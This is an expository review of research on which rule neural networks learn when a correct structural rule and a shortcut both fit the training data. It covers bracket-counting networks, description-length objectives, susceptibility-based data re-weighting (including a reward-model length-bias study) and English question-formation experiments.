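Exact counting scores badly on L1 and L2 because an LSTM needs large weights to saturate its gates. A single weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. Lan and colleagues could have used smaller weights, since an input of 18 already rounds a gate to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, but this would only reduce the L2 score to roughly 750, still far above the trained network's 42.

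MDL penalizes the precision of weights rather than their size. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator, plus markers for where each number ends. The weight 0.4, or 2/5, takes 13 bits, while 0.412, or 103/250, takes 33. A much larger weight, 127, takes fewer than 20. The trained network's weights are small but need many digits, so its description is longer.

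### Training can unlearn an exact counter

*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, a 2023 study by El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, found a similar problem in a network with a single ReLU unit. The unit's value changes as follows:

- After `(`: h(t) = max(0, U · h(t−1) + a)
- After `)`: h(t) = max(0, U · h(t−1) + b)

The unit provably counts exactly if and only if a is positive, b = −a and U = 1. When the weights were varied slightly around such values, the unit with exact weights kept counting correctly for longest on strings of 1,000 brackets. But on strings of up to 50 brackets, both cross-entropy and mean squared error were lowest at slightly different weights.

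Networks that started with weights that count brackets exactly made no errors on strings of 1,000 brackets before training. After training with cross-entropy on short Dyck-1 strings, ten such networks made their first error at symbol 844 on average. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) reports that trained networks with a single linear unit also generally fail to meet the conditions for exact counting.

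One likely reason is that the depth is above zero at about 94% of the positions in the training strings. A slightly larger upward step makes the network more confident at these positions, but makes it do somewhat worse at the few where the depth is zero. For example, if a is 1.01, b is −1 and U is 1, the leftover count is still below a threshold of 0.5 after a nested string of 50 brackets but reaches it after 100.

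More data of the same kind may not correct such errors. If the exact weights don't minimise the average loss over the whole distribution, a larger sample only helps training find the inexact minimum more precisely. For aⁿbⁿ, no network could have a lower cross-entropy than the exact one with unlimited data. But in Lan and colleagues' distribution, ten times as many strings would raise the largest n by only six or seven on average. Adding longer strings would therefore be a better way to make the network correct at n = 73 than drawing more from the same distribution.

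### Can description length fix the objective?

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages, including Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. They started with networks that solved each task perfectly and tested whether the networks still solved it perfectly after training on each objective. Gradient descent can't minimise a count of bits, because the count jumps as the weights change. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores.

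The table gives the length of the resulting networks and how far their loss on test strings was above the lowest possible value.

| Objective | Dyck-1 network, bits | Dyck-1 excess loss | Dyck-2 network, bits | Dyck-2 excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 113 | 0% | 579 | 0% |
| MDL | 113 | 0.1% | 327 | 2.0% |
| L1 penalty | 753 | 7.5% | 1,629 | 16.1% |
| L2 penalty | 1,140 | 10.7% | 2,248 | 21.3% |
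| No penalty | 353 | 15.1% | 1,757 | 12.5% |

The search replaced the perfect Dyck-1 network with a larger and less accurate one under every objective except MDL. Much of the decline in performance came from added units and connections. When only the weights could change, the excess loss on Dyck-1 was at most 1.3%. Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent on three of the languages, including Dyck-1, with L1, L2 or no penalty. It too moved from the perfect networks to ones that did worse on the test strings.

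Training with MDL did not keep the perfect network on Dyck-2 either. It produced a network whose description was 252 bits shorter, but which needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data. This network scores better under MDL because the total is shorter, even though it is less accurate. The extra bits needed to encode the data increase with the amount of data, while the length of the network's description does not. If they increase in proportion, about 29 times as much data would make the exact network score better. More data of the same kind can therefore help under MDL, provided the inexact network makes at least some errors on it.

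The evidence against standard objectives has limits too. Lan and colleagues examined a 51 × 51 grid of points on a flat slice of the roughly hundred-dimensional weight space around each network. They acknowledge that L1 or L2 might have a better optimum elsewhere with perfect accuracy, and that some flawed network might have a better MDL score than the perfect one. Starting from a perfect solution also tests only whether an objective would keep it, and gives little evidence about whether a search could find it. An earlier MDL search failed to learn Dyck-2, which Abudy and colleagues attribute to the limits of the search.

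Even a perfect search for the shortest description could choose the wrong bracket rule. When the training data fit both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, the labels take the same number of bits to encode under either one, so minimum description length (MDL) selects the rule whose network has the shorter description. A counter machine needs an extra rejecting state for nesting, which suggests that MDL would usually select equal-count.

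However, the answer can depend on a network's components. A ReLU unit that counts exactly can't fall below zero, so it ignores a surplus `)`. On `))((`, its value goes 0, 0, 1, 2, so a network that accepts only at zero rejects the string. It rejects every other separating example for the same reason. This network doesn't follow the nested rule either, since it accepts `())`, but a counter that can go below zero would need a separate check to reject the separating examples.

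## Can examples that both rules label alike still tip the choice?

Changing the proportions of different strings in an ambiguous dataset leaves the equal-count and nested rules equally accurate. But the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution, depends on those proportions. If training simply picked the shortest program or description that fits the labels, the proportions would not affect which rule a network learns. Wang and Murfet used the LLC's dependence on them to predict which strings would push training towards each rule. They then trained networks on datasets containing more of those strings, all of which both rules label alike.

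### How one string changes a solution's LLC

Wang and Murfet estimate the LLC using random weight changes that favour settings with low loss. If a designer gives a string x slightly more weight in the training data, settings that do well on x become more likely, so the average rise in loss can change, and the estimate with it. The rate of this change is the solution's susceptibility to x. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models, for example by shifting the training text slightly towards legal documents.

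Measuring a susceptibility doesn't require retraining, because it equals a covariance over the weight settings already sampled:

χ(x) = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(x, w) − L(w)].

Here φ(w) is the loss at setting w minus the loss of the trained network, ℓ(x, w) is the loss on x alone, and L(w) is the average loss over the training distribution.

Suppose four equally likely settings have excess losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some small unit. Their losses on x differ from their average losses by +2, +1, −1 and −2. The covariance between these differences and the excess losses is −1.75, so the susceptibility is +1.75. Giving x more weight makes the last two settings more likely, because they do relatively well on x. Those settings also have the highest excess losses, so the average excess loss rises, and so does the estimated LLC.

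*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimates of this kind approach the true susceptibility as the amount of data grows. But a susceptibility is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a very small change in the data and may poorly predict the effect of a large one.

### From a target to a set of weights

For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix with two rows and m columns. Each column corresponds to a training string, and the rows give that string's effect on the LLC of the nested solution and of the equal-count solution. A made-up example with three strings shows how they use the matrix.

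| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the nested solution's LLC | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on the equal-count solution's LLC | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At equal loss, the theory says that training favours the solution with the lower LLC. To favour nesting, the designer therefore wants to lower the nested LLC by some small amount ε and raise the equal-count LLC by the same amount. Many changes to the data would do this. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, which they find with a standard tool called the pseudo-inverse. If χᴺ and χᴱ are the nested and equal-count rows, the change in the weight of each string is

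dh = ε [(a + b)χᴱ − (b + c)χᴺ] / (ac − b²),

where a and c are the sums of squares of χᴺ and χᴱ, and b is the sum of their products.

In the example, a and c are both 5 and b is 1. The formula lowers string 1's weight by ε/2, raises string 2's by ε/2 and leaves string 3's unchanged. Multiplying these changes by each row confirms that the nested LLC falls by ε and the equal-count LLC rises by ε.

The changes are proportional to χᴱ − χᴺ, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. They derive this form for rows that are uncorrelated and equal in size, but equal size is enough, because when a = c the formula reduces to ε(χᴱ − χᴺ)/(a − b) for any b. If the two rows are nearly identical, the gap is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy estimates.

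### "Almost nested" and "almost equal" strings

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 random training strings in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They compared the average for the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, all about 91%, with the average for the three lowest, which scored 11.1%, 0.1% and 0%.

They did not train on the weights that the formula gives. As Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, an introduction to the method, the gap served to pick out extreme strings. Wang and Murfet looked for what those strings had in common and wrote programs to generate more of them. The measurements suggested where to look, but human judgement defined the two categories:

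- An "almost nested" string is a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets. These strings had high susceptibility in the nested networks, so adding them should favour equal-count.
- An "almost equal" string has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and its depth is below zero at least as often as it is above zero. These strings had high susceptibility in the equal-count networks, so adding them should favour nesting.

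Wang and Murfet used more discretion in choosing the second category. The most extreme strings at that end of the scale were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet could see no clear pattern in them. They turned to the incorrect strings, which were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

### Retraining on the new mixtures

Both new datasets keep the 100,000 nested strings and replace some of the 100,000 negatives. Wang and Murfet trained 100 three-layer networks on each, as they had on the original data.

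| Training data | Ordinary negatives removed | Negatives added | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | 36,600 | 2 copies of 18,300 strings | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | 67,100 | 4 copies of 19,000 strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the Almost Nested data learned the equal-count rule. On average they rejected only four in 1,000 separating examples. No label in the dataset favoured equal-count over nesting, so the mix of ambiguous strings was enough to determine the outcome for every seed.

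The Almost Equal data moved the mean in the intended direction but fell far short of that. Wang and Murfet do not say how many networks learned the nested rule, and a mean of 0.497 does not imply that half did. At most 55 of the 100 can have rejected 90% or more of the separating examples, because 56 such networks would alone put the mean above 0.5. On the original data the limit is 34. The rise in the mean is probably not due to chance. It would be at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs were independent, but runs that share initial weights or a data order are not fully independent.

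The same method therefore produced the shortcut every time, but the intended rule about half the time at best. A designer who wanted the nested rule could not rely on the Almost Equal data.

Wang and Murfet argue that the difference arises because adding a rare kind of string has more effect than adding a common one, and almost nested strings are rarer than almost equal ones in random data. By their counts, the new datasets contain roughly 60 times as many almost nested strings as the original and 17 times as many almost equal ones. The three-layer networks' existing lean towards equal-count may also matter. Repeating the experiment with two-layer networks, which lean towards nesting, would help to separate these explanations.

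### Did the LLC change as planned?

Wang and Murfet also measured the LLC of 15 of the original three-layer networks on each dataset. On the Almost Nested data, as planned, the LLC rose substantially in networks with high OOD accuracy and hardly changed in those that followed equal-count.

Wang and Murfet expected the strings added in the Almost Equal data to raise the LLC of the equal-count networks. The LLC fell in every network, and much further in those that leaned towards nesting. Nesting still became the simpler solution relative to equal-count, so the prediction about training was correct, but not for the reason they had intended. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method based on very small changes. That is plausible, since the added strings make up more than two-thirds of the negatives.

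In both tests, the networks moved towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's, which supports the claim that training favours the solution with the lower LLC. The evidence that susceptibilities predict how the LLC will change is weaker, because the prediction was right in one test and wrong in the other. Two tests are little evidence for either claim, and guessing by coin flip would get both directions right a quarter of the time.

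The LLC may also not be the cause, because a small difference in loss can outweigh it. An extra loss of 0.00017 on each of the 36,600 strings added to the Almost Nested data would count against the nested solution as much as an LLC 0.5 higher. Such small differences are most likely on near-misses. Comparing the losses of both kinds of network on the added strings would show whether this matters.

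### A possible explanation: the size of the violation

The theory doesn't clearly explain why these strings favour one rule or the other. The strings may differ in how clearly they break the nested rule, though this is a conjecture and does not come from Wang and Murfet. The string `(())))` is almost nested, while `))))((` is almost equal.

| | `(())))` | `))))((` |
|---|---|---|
| Opens and closes | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
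| Depth after each symbol | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | −1, −2, −3, −4, −3, −2 |
| Positions below zero | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Average error signal | 0.09 | 0.82 |

In both strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, so they are equally easy for a network that only compares totals. A network that checks prefixes finds a violation at two positions in the first string and at all six in the second. The last row shows the signal from the hand-built transformer in *The Transformer Cookbook*, which divides the size of each violation by its position and averages over the string. The signal is about nine times as strong for `))))((` as for the first string. In an almost nested string of 40 brackets, it is only 0.002.

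If trained networks work in a similar way, checking prefixes is hard to do well on almost nested strings and adds nothing beyond comparing totals. Even a crude prefix check can reject almost equal strings. This would explain why the LLC of the nesting networks rose on one dataset and fell on the other.

This explanation is incomplete. The totals in unequal strings of length 20 differ by 4.3 on average, so both kinds of added string are closer to equality than a typical negative. Comparing totals should therefore have become harder on both datasets, yet the LLC of the equal-count networks did not rise on either. A direct test would add strings whose totals all differ by two and vary only the number of positions below zero.

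The almost equal strings may also favor a simpler rule than a full prefix check. Taken literally, Wang and Murfet's recipe compares the time spent below and above zero after every bracket, not just at the end. A string that starts with `(` fails the first comparison, so every added string starts with `)`. Judging by the first symbol alone would then classify about 92% of the Almost Equal data correctly, compared with 75% of the original data and 66% of the Almost Nested data.

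A network that checked the first symbol and compared totals would fit the Almost Equal data perfectly and reject about 55% of separating examples. Some of the rise to 0.497 could come from such networks, which haven't learned to check nesting. Li and colleagues found the first-symbol check only in one-layer networks, so three-layer networks may not use it. Separately scoring the examples that start with `(` would settle the question, because a network that uses only these two checks would accept all of them.

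### Repeated copies and missing comparisons

Wang and Murfet made several changes at once to the Almost Equal data. They removed most of the ordinary negatives, added a new kind and included four copies of each new string. Training makes five passes through the dataset, so a network trains on each of those strings 20 times instead of five.

Repetition can affect training by itself. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites work by Hernandez and colleagues showing that repeated data can harm language models, mostly within a particular range of repetition frequencies. The bracket experiment does not control for this. A suitable control would replace the same number of ordinary negatives with repeated copies of other ordinary negatives.

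Repetition alone can't explain the main result, because both new datasets contain repeated strings and the networks moved in opposite directions. Repetition could still have changed the size of either effect. The loss of variety could have too, since the Almost Equal data has about 52,000 distinct negatives instead of 100,000.

The reported counts for the Almost Equal data also don't match, though those for the Almost Nested data do. Four copies of 19,000 strings make 76,000, but Wang and Murfet report removing only 67,100. Either the dataset grew to 208,900 strings, or the number of distinct strings was closer to 16,800. The discrepancy is too small to explain the results, but it means no one can repeat the experiment exactly from the written description.

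Two categories chosen with the help of susceptibilities had large effects, but the experiment included no categories chosen by intuition or at random, so it doesn't show how much the susceptibilities contributed. A researcher could guess without any measurements that strings close to the boundary between correct and incorrect would affect what a network learns.

### Needing both solutions in advance

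A designer needs at least one trained network of each kind to calculate the gap. This is easy in the three-layer setting, because ordinary training produces both. If training never produced the intended rule, the designer would have no nested solution on which to measure susceptibilities.

The designer also has to know which kind each network is. Wang and Murfet sorted their networks by OOD accuracy, which they could calculate only because they had separating examples with known correct answers. They left those examples out of the new training sets, but the method still depended on them. A designer who has such examples may find it easier to train on some of them directly. Choosing among ambiguous strings is more useful when a designer can tell the two kinds of network apart but can't produce enough separating examples to train on.

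Measurement also takes a lot of computation. For the bracket networks, Wang and Murfet took 20,000 samples of the weights around each solution and calculated the loss on all 1,024 strings for each sample. That is about 20 million loss calculations per network, while training each one took only a million strings.

### Tests on language models

Wang and Murfet also tried the method on a language model with three million parameters. They targeted its induction circuit, a group of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. This time they used the susceptibilities to set the training weights directly. Giving the relevant words no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the normal weight made it form sooner. This is a less demanding test than the bracket task, because without the examples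 that a circuit helps to predict, learning it no longer reduces the training loss.

No independent group appears to have repeated the bracket experiment. In the main follow-up, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train other models. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and they often learn to give longer responses higher scores.

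In public datasets of this type, the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, so a preference for length helps a model fit the data. In the bracket data, neither rule has such an advantage. Re-weighting here has to counteract the advantage of length as well as any difference in simplicity.

Wang and colleagues used a benchmark that varies correctness and style separately. In its Easy pairs the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, in its Normal pairs the styles match, and in its Hard pairs the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. The Hard pairs are the separating examples. One target was higher loss on Easy pairs and lower loss on Normal and Hard pairs. A finer target set separate goals for five subject areas. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

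| Test | Original data | Simple target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| All three combined | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| A second benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, the gain on Hard pairs and the loss on Easy pairs almost cancelled out. The model relied less on style but became no better at judging responses of the same style. The finer target improved overall accuracy on the first benchmark but reduced it by more than four points on the second. Both benchmarks influenced the choice of settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

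The simple target also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to answer them. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, presumably because they reward length. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, they recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

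Wang and colleagues also re-weighted the data by length alone, a comparison that the bracket experiment lacks. Hard accuracy overshot, ending above Easy accuracy, and performance on the second benchmark dropped much more than with susceptibilities. The susceptibilities therefore provided information that a simple rule about length did not.

The intervention changed some labels as well as the proportions. The formula gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight under the simple target and 18.1% under the finer one. Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs, which reverses the label. In the bracket experiment, by contrast, every label stayed correct. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that changes this large are outside the range where the theory applies, so the theory gives a direction for the change but doesn't guarantee its effect.

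Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but the weights could be reused. Without new measurements, the simple target's weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model from the same family and by 13.6 points in a larger one. In a model from a different family, they raised it by only 2.8 points, little more than the measurement uncertainty. Reusing weights might be riskier in the bracket task, where adding a single layer can reverse which rule most networks follow.

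## How do the structure and variety of training examples change the outcome?

Wang and Murfet added training strings that both bracket rules label the same way, and this changed which rule the networks learned. Experiments on English grammar have varied the training data more systematically, changing both sentence structure and the number of different structures. Most of these experiments use question formation, the task most similar to the bracket task. The main studies trained 50 or 80 networks on each dataset.

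### Two rules for making a question

In question formation, the task from Chomsky's argument, a network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question. The shortcut, move-first, moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and depends only on word order. The correct rule, move-main, moves the main clause's auxiliary instead. Researchers call this rule hierarchical because it depends on how the sentence's phrases fit together.

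| | Ambiguous sentence | Separating sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Move-first | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Move-main | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the separating sentence, the clause "who doesn't sing" comes between the main subject and its verb, which linguists call centre embedding. The ambiguous sentence is right-branching, because its extra clause comes at the end. Training questions never come from centre-embedded statements, so both rules fit every training question. On separating sentences, a network scores 0% if it follows move-first and 100% if it follows move-main. Most studies score only the first word of the question.

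Half of the usual training set is a side task in which the network copies a statement unchanged. These statements can be centre-embedded. McCoy and colleagues added copying in their 2018 experiment because a network trained without any clauses attached to subjects might learn that English doesn't allow them. Copied statements don't show which auxiliary to move in a question, so the question task remains ambiguous.

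### Architecture, training time and objective

Researchers first looked to the architecture to explain the choice. In the 2018 experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained 1,200 recurrent networks across six architectures and two versions of English. Only one architecture, a GRU with attention, strongly preferred move-main. One version of English used auxiliaries such as "can", which have the same form for every subject, and the other used "do" and "does", which agree with the subject. All six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often when the language had agreement, an early sign that other patterns in the data can influence an ambiguous choice.

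In McCoy and colleagues' 2020 study, with one type of attention, the median LSTM chose the main auxiliary for 5% of separating sentences and the median GRU for 78%. They suspected that the LSTM's unlimited memory cell was responsible, since a network that can count words can keep track of their positions. When they restricted the cell to values between −1 and 1, the LSTM's figure rose to 43%. Removing the same restriction from the GRU lowered its figure to 54%. The unlimited cell that lets an LSTM count brackets accurately therefore seems to make a shortcut based on word order easier to learn.

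Jackson Petty and Robert Frank concluded in 2021 that transformers also generalize linearly, following word order. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained ten networks at each depth and continued long after accuracy on ordinary test sentences had levelled off. Networks of the best depth averaged less than 40% on separating questions at the point where earlier studies would have stopped, and nearly 90% by the end of training.

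They named this late change structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, a network first memorizes its training set and much later generalizes to new examples of the same kind. In structural grokking, it already handles such examples and later switches to a rule that also works on examples that separate the two rules. They tested five depths, from two to ten layers. Most seeds made the switch at intermediate depths, but few did at the shallowest and deepest. Petty and Frank's transformers had only one to three layers.

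Ahuja and colleagues pointed out that the training objectives also differed. Earlier studies had trained networks only to produce the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, in which the network also predicts each word of the input. In a comparison of five training objectives on five grammar tasks, only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. On English questions, it averaged about 76% over five seeds. The best alternative, a deeper network that was given the same text but trained only to predict the output, averaged 60%.

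Networks trained to classify which auxiliary should move had no copying examples, so their training data contained no centre-embedded statements. They may have failed because of this gap rather than because of the objective. But networks trained to write out the whole question did have copying examples and still did worse than language models, so the objective appears to matter.

### The side task can decide the main task

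Qin and colleagues tested the effect of the copying examples by keeping all the training questions and changing only which statements the network had to copy. They trained six-layer transformer language models on each dataset, using the same 50 seeds each time.

| Statements in the copying task | Result on separating questions |
|---|---|
| None | no seed learned move-main |
| Right-branching only | no seed learned move-main |
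| Centre-embedded only | most seeds strongly favoured move-main |

Every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions, but none of the 50 runs without centre-embedded sentences succeeded. The true success rate for such runs is therefore unlikely to be above about 6%.

Networks that failed to learn move-main did not always learn move-first. When all the statements to copy were right-branching, the median network scored about 25% on separating questions, as expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries. When 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, networks consistently scored 0%, so a few complex examples had replaced guessing with consistent use of the move-first shortcut. Compared with copying only centre-embedded statements, copying a mix with just 1% right-branching statements made networks substantially less likely to learn move-main.

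Qin and colleagues found a similar effect in tense inflection, where the shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest preceding noun instead of its subject. This task doesn't need copying, because even a centre-embedded sentence can fit both rules. For example, in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", the subject and the nearest noun are both plural, so both rules give "are".

They varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most networks scored below chance on right-branching separating sentences and near chance on centre-embedded ones. By 50%, most networks succeeded on both. Like Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, this one changed only the mix of ambiguous examples.

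### Why sentences outside the question task matter

A language model has to predict the words of a statement before it can copy them. McCoy and colleagues used statements like "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks". The auxiliary after "confuse" has to be plural because its subject is "walruses". A network that relied on the nearest noun, "newt", would wrongly predict "does". To predict the right form, a network has to keep track of which noun goes with which verb.

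The same information identifies the main auxiliary, so a network that already represents that information has less to learn for move-main. Qin and colleagues point out that in right-branching sentences the subject is next to its verb, so a network can predict the verb from the preceding word alone. This would also help explain the advantage of language modelling, because a network trained only on its output can copy the auxiliary from the input without working out why it is singular or plural.

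The explanation doesn't cover tense inflection, where the nearest noun gives the right verb form in every training sentence. Qin and colleagues suggest that centre embedding still makes word-order rules less efficient, because the inserted clauses vary in length and each has its own subject and verb.

Evidence about structure may transfer only if the tasks share vocabulary. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on Wikipedia text in one language, then on English text after removing sentences that distinguish the two agreement rules. The first language's text included sentences that support the structural rule in one condition but not in the other. The table gives percent accuracy on English agreement, where chance is 50%.

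| First language | Without structural evidence | With structural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The gains were small even when both stages were in English, and they disappeared when the researchers gave the English words different code numbers in each stage, so that the model could not recognise them as the same words. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the copied statements and the questions shared a vocabulary, and the network trained on both at once. Either difference could explain why the side task had a much larger effect there.

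### Variety can make the structural rule simpler

Ahuja and colleagues propose a simplicity-based explanation for a reduced version of the agreement task. They wrote a hierarchical grammar, which builds sentences from phrases, and a linear one, which produces them word by word and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. They scored each grammar by adding the log of its prior probability, which is higher for smaller grammars, to the log probability it gives the data. A third grammar was very small and allowed any type of word to follow any other.

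| | 12 sentence types | 120 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: grammar + data | −169 − 34 = −203 | −367 − 639 = −1,006 |
| Linear: grammar + data | −190 − 30 = −220 | −619 − 616 = −1,235 |
| Any order: grammar + data | −51 − 121 = −172 | −58 − 2,297 = −2,355 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the highest total because it can use the same rules for a phrase wherever the phrase appears, while the linear grammar has to repeat them. With 12 types, reusing rules avoids less repetition, and the grammar that allows any order has the highest total.

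Transformers followed the same pattern. They chose the structurally correct verb almost every time after training on 50,000 sentences drawn from the 120 types, but only about half the time, which is chance, after training on the same number drawn from the 12 types. The difference therefore came from the sentence types.

This comparison shows how more varied data can make one rule simpler relative to another, even when both fit all the data. The evidence is only a correlation across two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that transformers contain such grammars.

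### Too little variety, and too much to memorise

Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting the distinct syntax trees in the copying task. A syntax tree shows how a sentence divides into phrases. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree because they differ only in vocabulary. To test the effect of variety, they changed the number of trees among the statements while keeping each dataset at 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements.

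To measure how much a network wavers during training, they tested it on separating sentences every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t−1)|.

TV stands for total variation, Acc(t) is the accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests, about 150 in a full run. A network whose accuracy rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a TV of 100/150, or 0.67 percentage points, however quickly it rises. One whose accuracy moves 20 points up or down between every two consecutive tests has a TV of about 20. TV is therefore much larger for repeated reversals than for a single late improvement.

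| Distinct trees among copied statements | Accuracy during training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | memorises familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | unstable | differs between seeds |
| 50 or more | stable | follows move-main |

When all the copied statements had the same tree, the memorising networks applied move-main to new questions whose statements had that tree or a similar one, so they had not simply stored the answers. On very different trees, they did no better than guessing. A test that used only familiar trees would therefore make a network seem to have learned the intended rule. When the copied statements had five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test sentence was to those statements.

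More variety can also lead networks to the unintended rule. Qin and colleagues also used copying data that was 99% right-branching and varied the number of trees in the remaining 1%. Again, networks memorised with few trees and were unstable at intermediate numbers, but with many trees they settled on move-first. In these experiments, variety determined whether a network applied any rule consistently, and the type of sentence largely determined which rule it learned.

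### Networks that switch between rules

Mixing the two types of statement also made training unstable. Across five mixtures, Qin and colleagues found that every stable run ended near 0% or 100%, while runs that ended in between were still fluctuating. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs followed one rule and some followed the other. This pattern applies to varied data, since networks that memorise a few trees can be stable without following either rule.

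On the original dataset, all 50 runs had fallen to 0% accuracy on separating questions by the time the training loss levelled off. Many later improved, but often with large reversals, and some were still unstable at the end of training. The training loss and the accuracy on ordinary questions did not reflect these changes. An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training stops.

Experiments by Ahuja and colleagues suggest how a network could change so quickly. They took a transformer that scored 30% on separating questions after 15,000 steps and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. Keeping one set of heads produced a smaller network that scored 100% on these questions, while keeping another produced one that scored 0% but still answered every ordinary question correctly. The same procedure did not work on untrained networks, so it was not creating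 the rules itself. Both smaller networks persisted through the rest of training, so a modest change in their relative influence might be enough to change the full network's answer.

A small amount of competing data can also be worse than none in other tasks. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained transformers on sequences that followed two different rules. Adding a little data from one rule could stop a network from generalizing on the other, but adding enough could help it generalize on the other rule when that rule's own data were insufficient. The curves average only four seeds, so they show less about individual runs than the English experiments do.

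### What an average score hides

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 networks for each setting of the question task, for twice as many steps as Qin and colleagues had. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the three-layer networks clustered around 70% on separating questions. The six-layer networks formed two groups, most at 100% and some at 0%.

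The two patterns call for different responses, even when the averages are the same. If every network scores 70%, training more copies will not help much. If seven in ten score 100% and the others score 0%, a designer who has a few sentences that separate the algorithm from the shortcut can train several networks and keep a good one. Without such sentences, the designer has a three-in-ten chance of choosing a network that always uses the shortcut.

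Centre embedding made networks much more likely to learn the intended rule, but some of the six-layer networks still learned move-first when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the data may not have been varied enough.

Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they measured the loss, which also reflects how confident a network is, so the groups are not a result of scoring each answer as right or wrong. They found similar groups among transformers that had learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could mistake a gradual change in the odds of success for a sudden new ability.

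Average performance can fall while the successful networks do as well or better. This happened at some network sizes in a separate task, where transformers had to count through longer ranges of numbers than in training. A smaller share of the larger networks succeeded, but those that did were no worse than the successful smaller ones.

Scoring only the first word of a question can hide errors too. DuSell and Cotterell found that ordinary transformers favoured the main auxiliary as the first word, but gave the complete question produced by move-first a higher probability than the correct one. Adding a stack-like component raised the average probability of the complete correct question to 32%, compared with roughly 0% in most earlier work. A network that scores near 100% on the first word may therefore still be unable to carry out the whole transformation.

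### Which findings apply to brackets?

Researchers have tested only some of these findings on Dyck languages.

| Finding in English | Evidence from Dyck languages |
|---|---|
| The structural rule often appears late | also found on Dyck-1 and a version of Dyck-20 |
| Intermediate depth works best | consistent on Dyck-1, but from only three depths |
| Outcomes form two groups | partly, with many networks in between |
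| The mix of ambiguous examples changes the rule | also found on Dyck-1 |
| A side task with nested structure changes the rule | not tested |
| Low variety leads to memorising, then instability | not tested |
| Stable runs end near 0% or 100% | not tested with a measure of instability |

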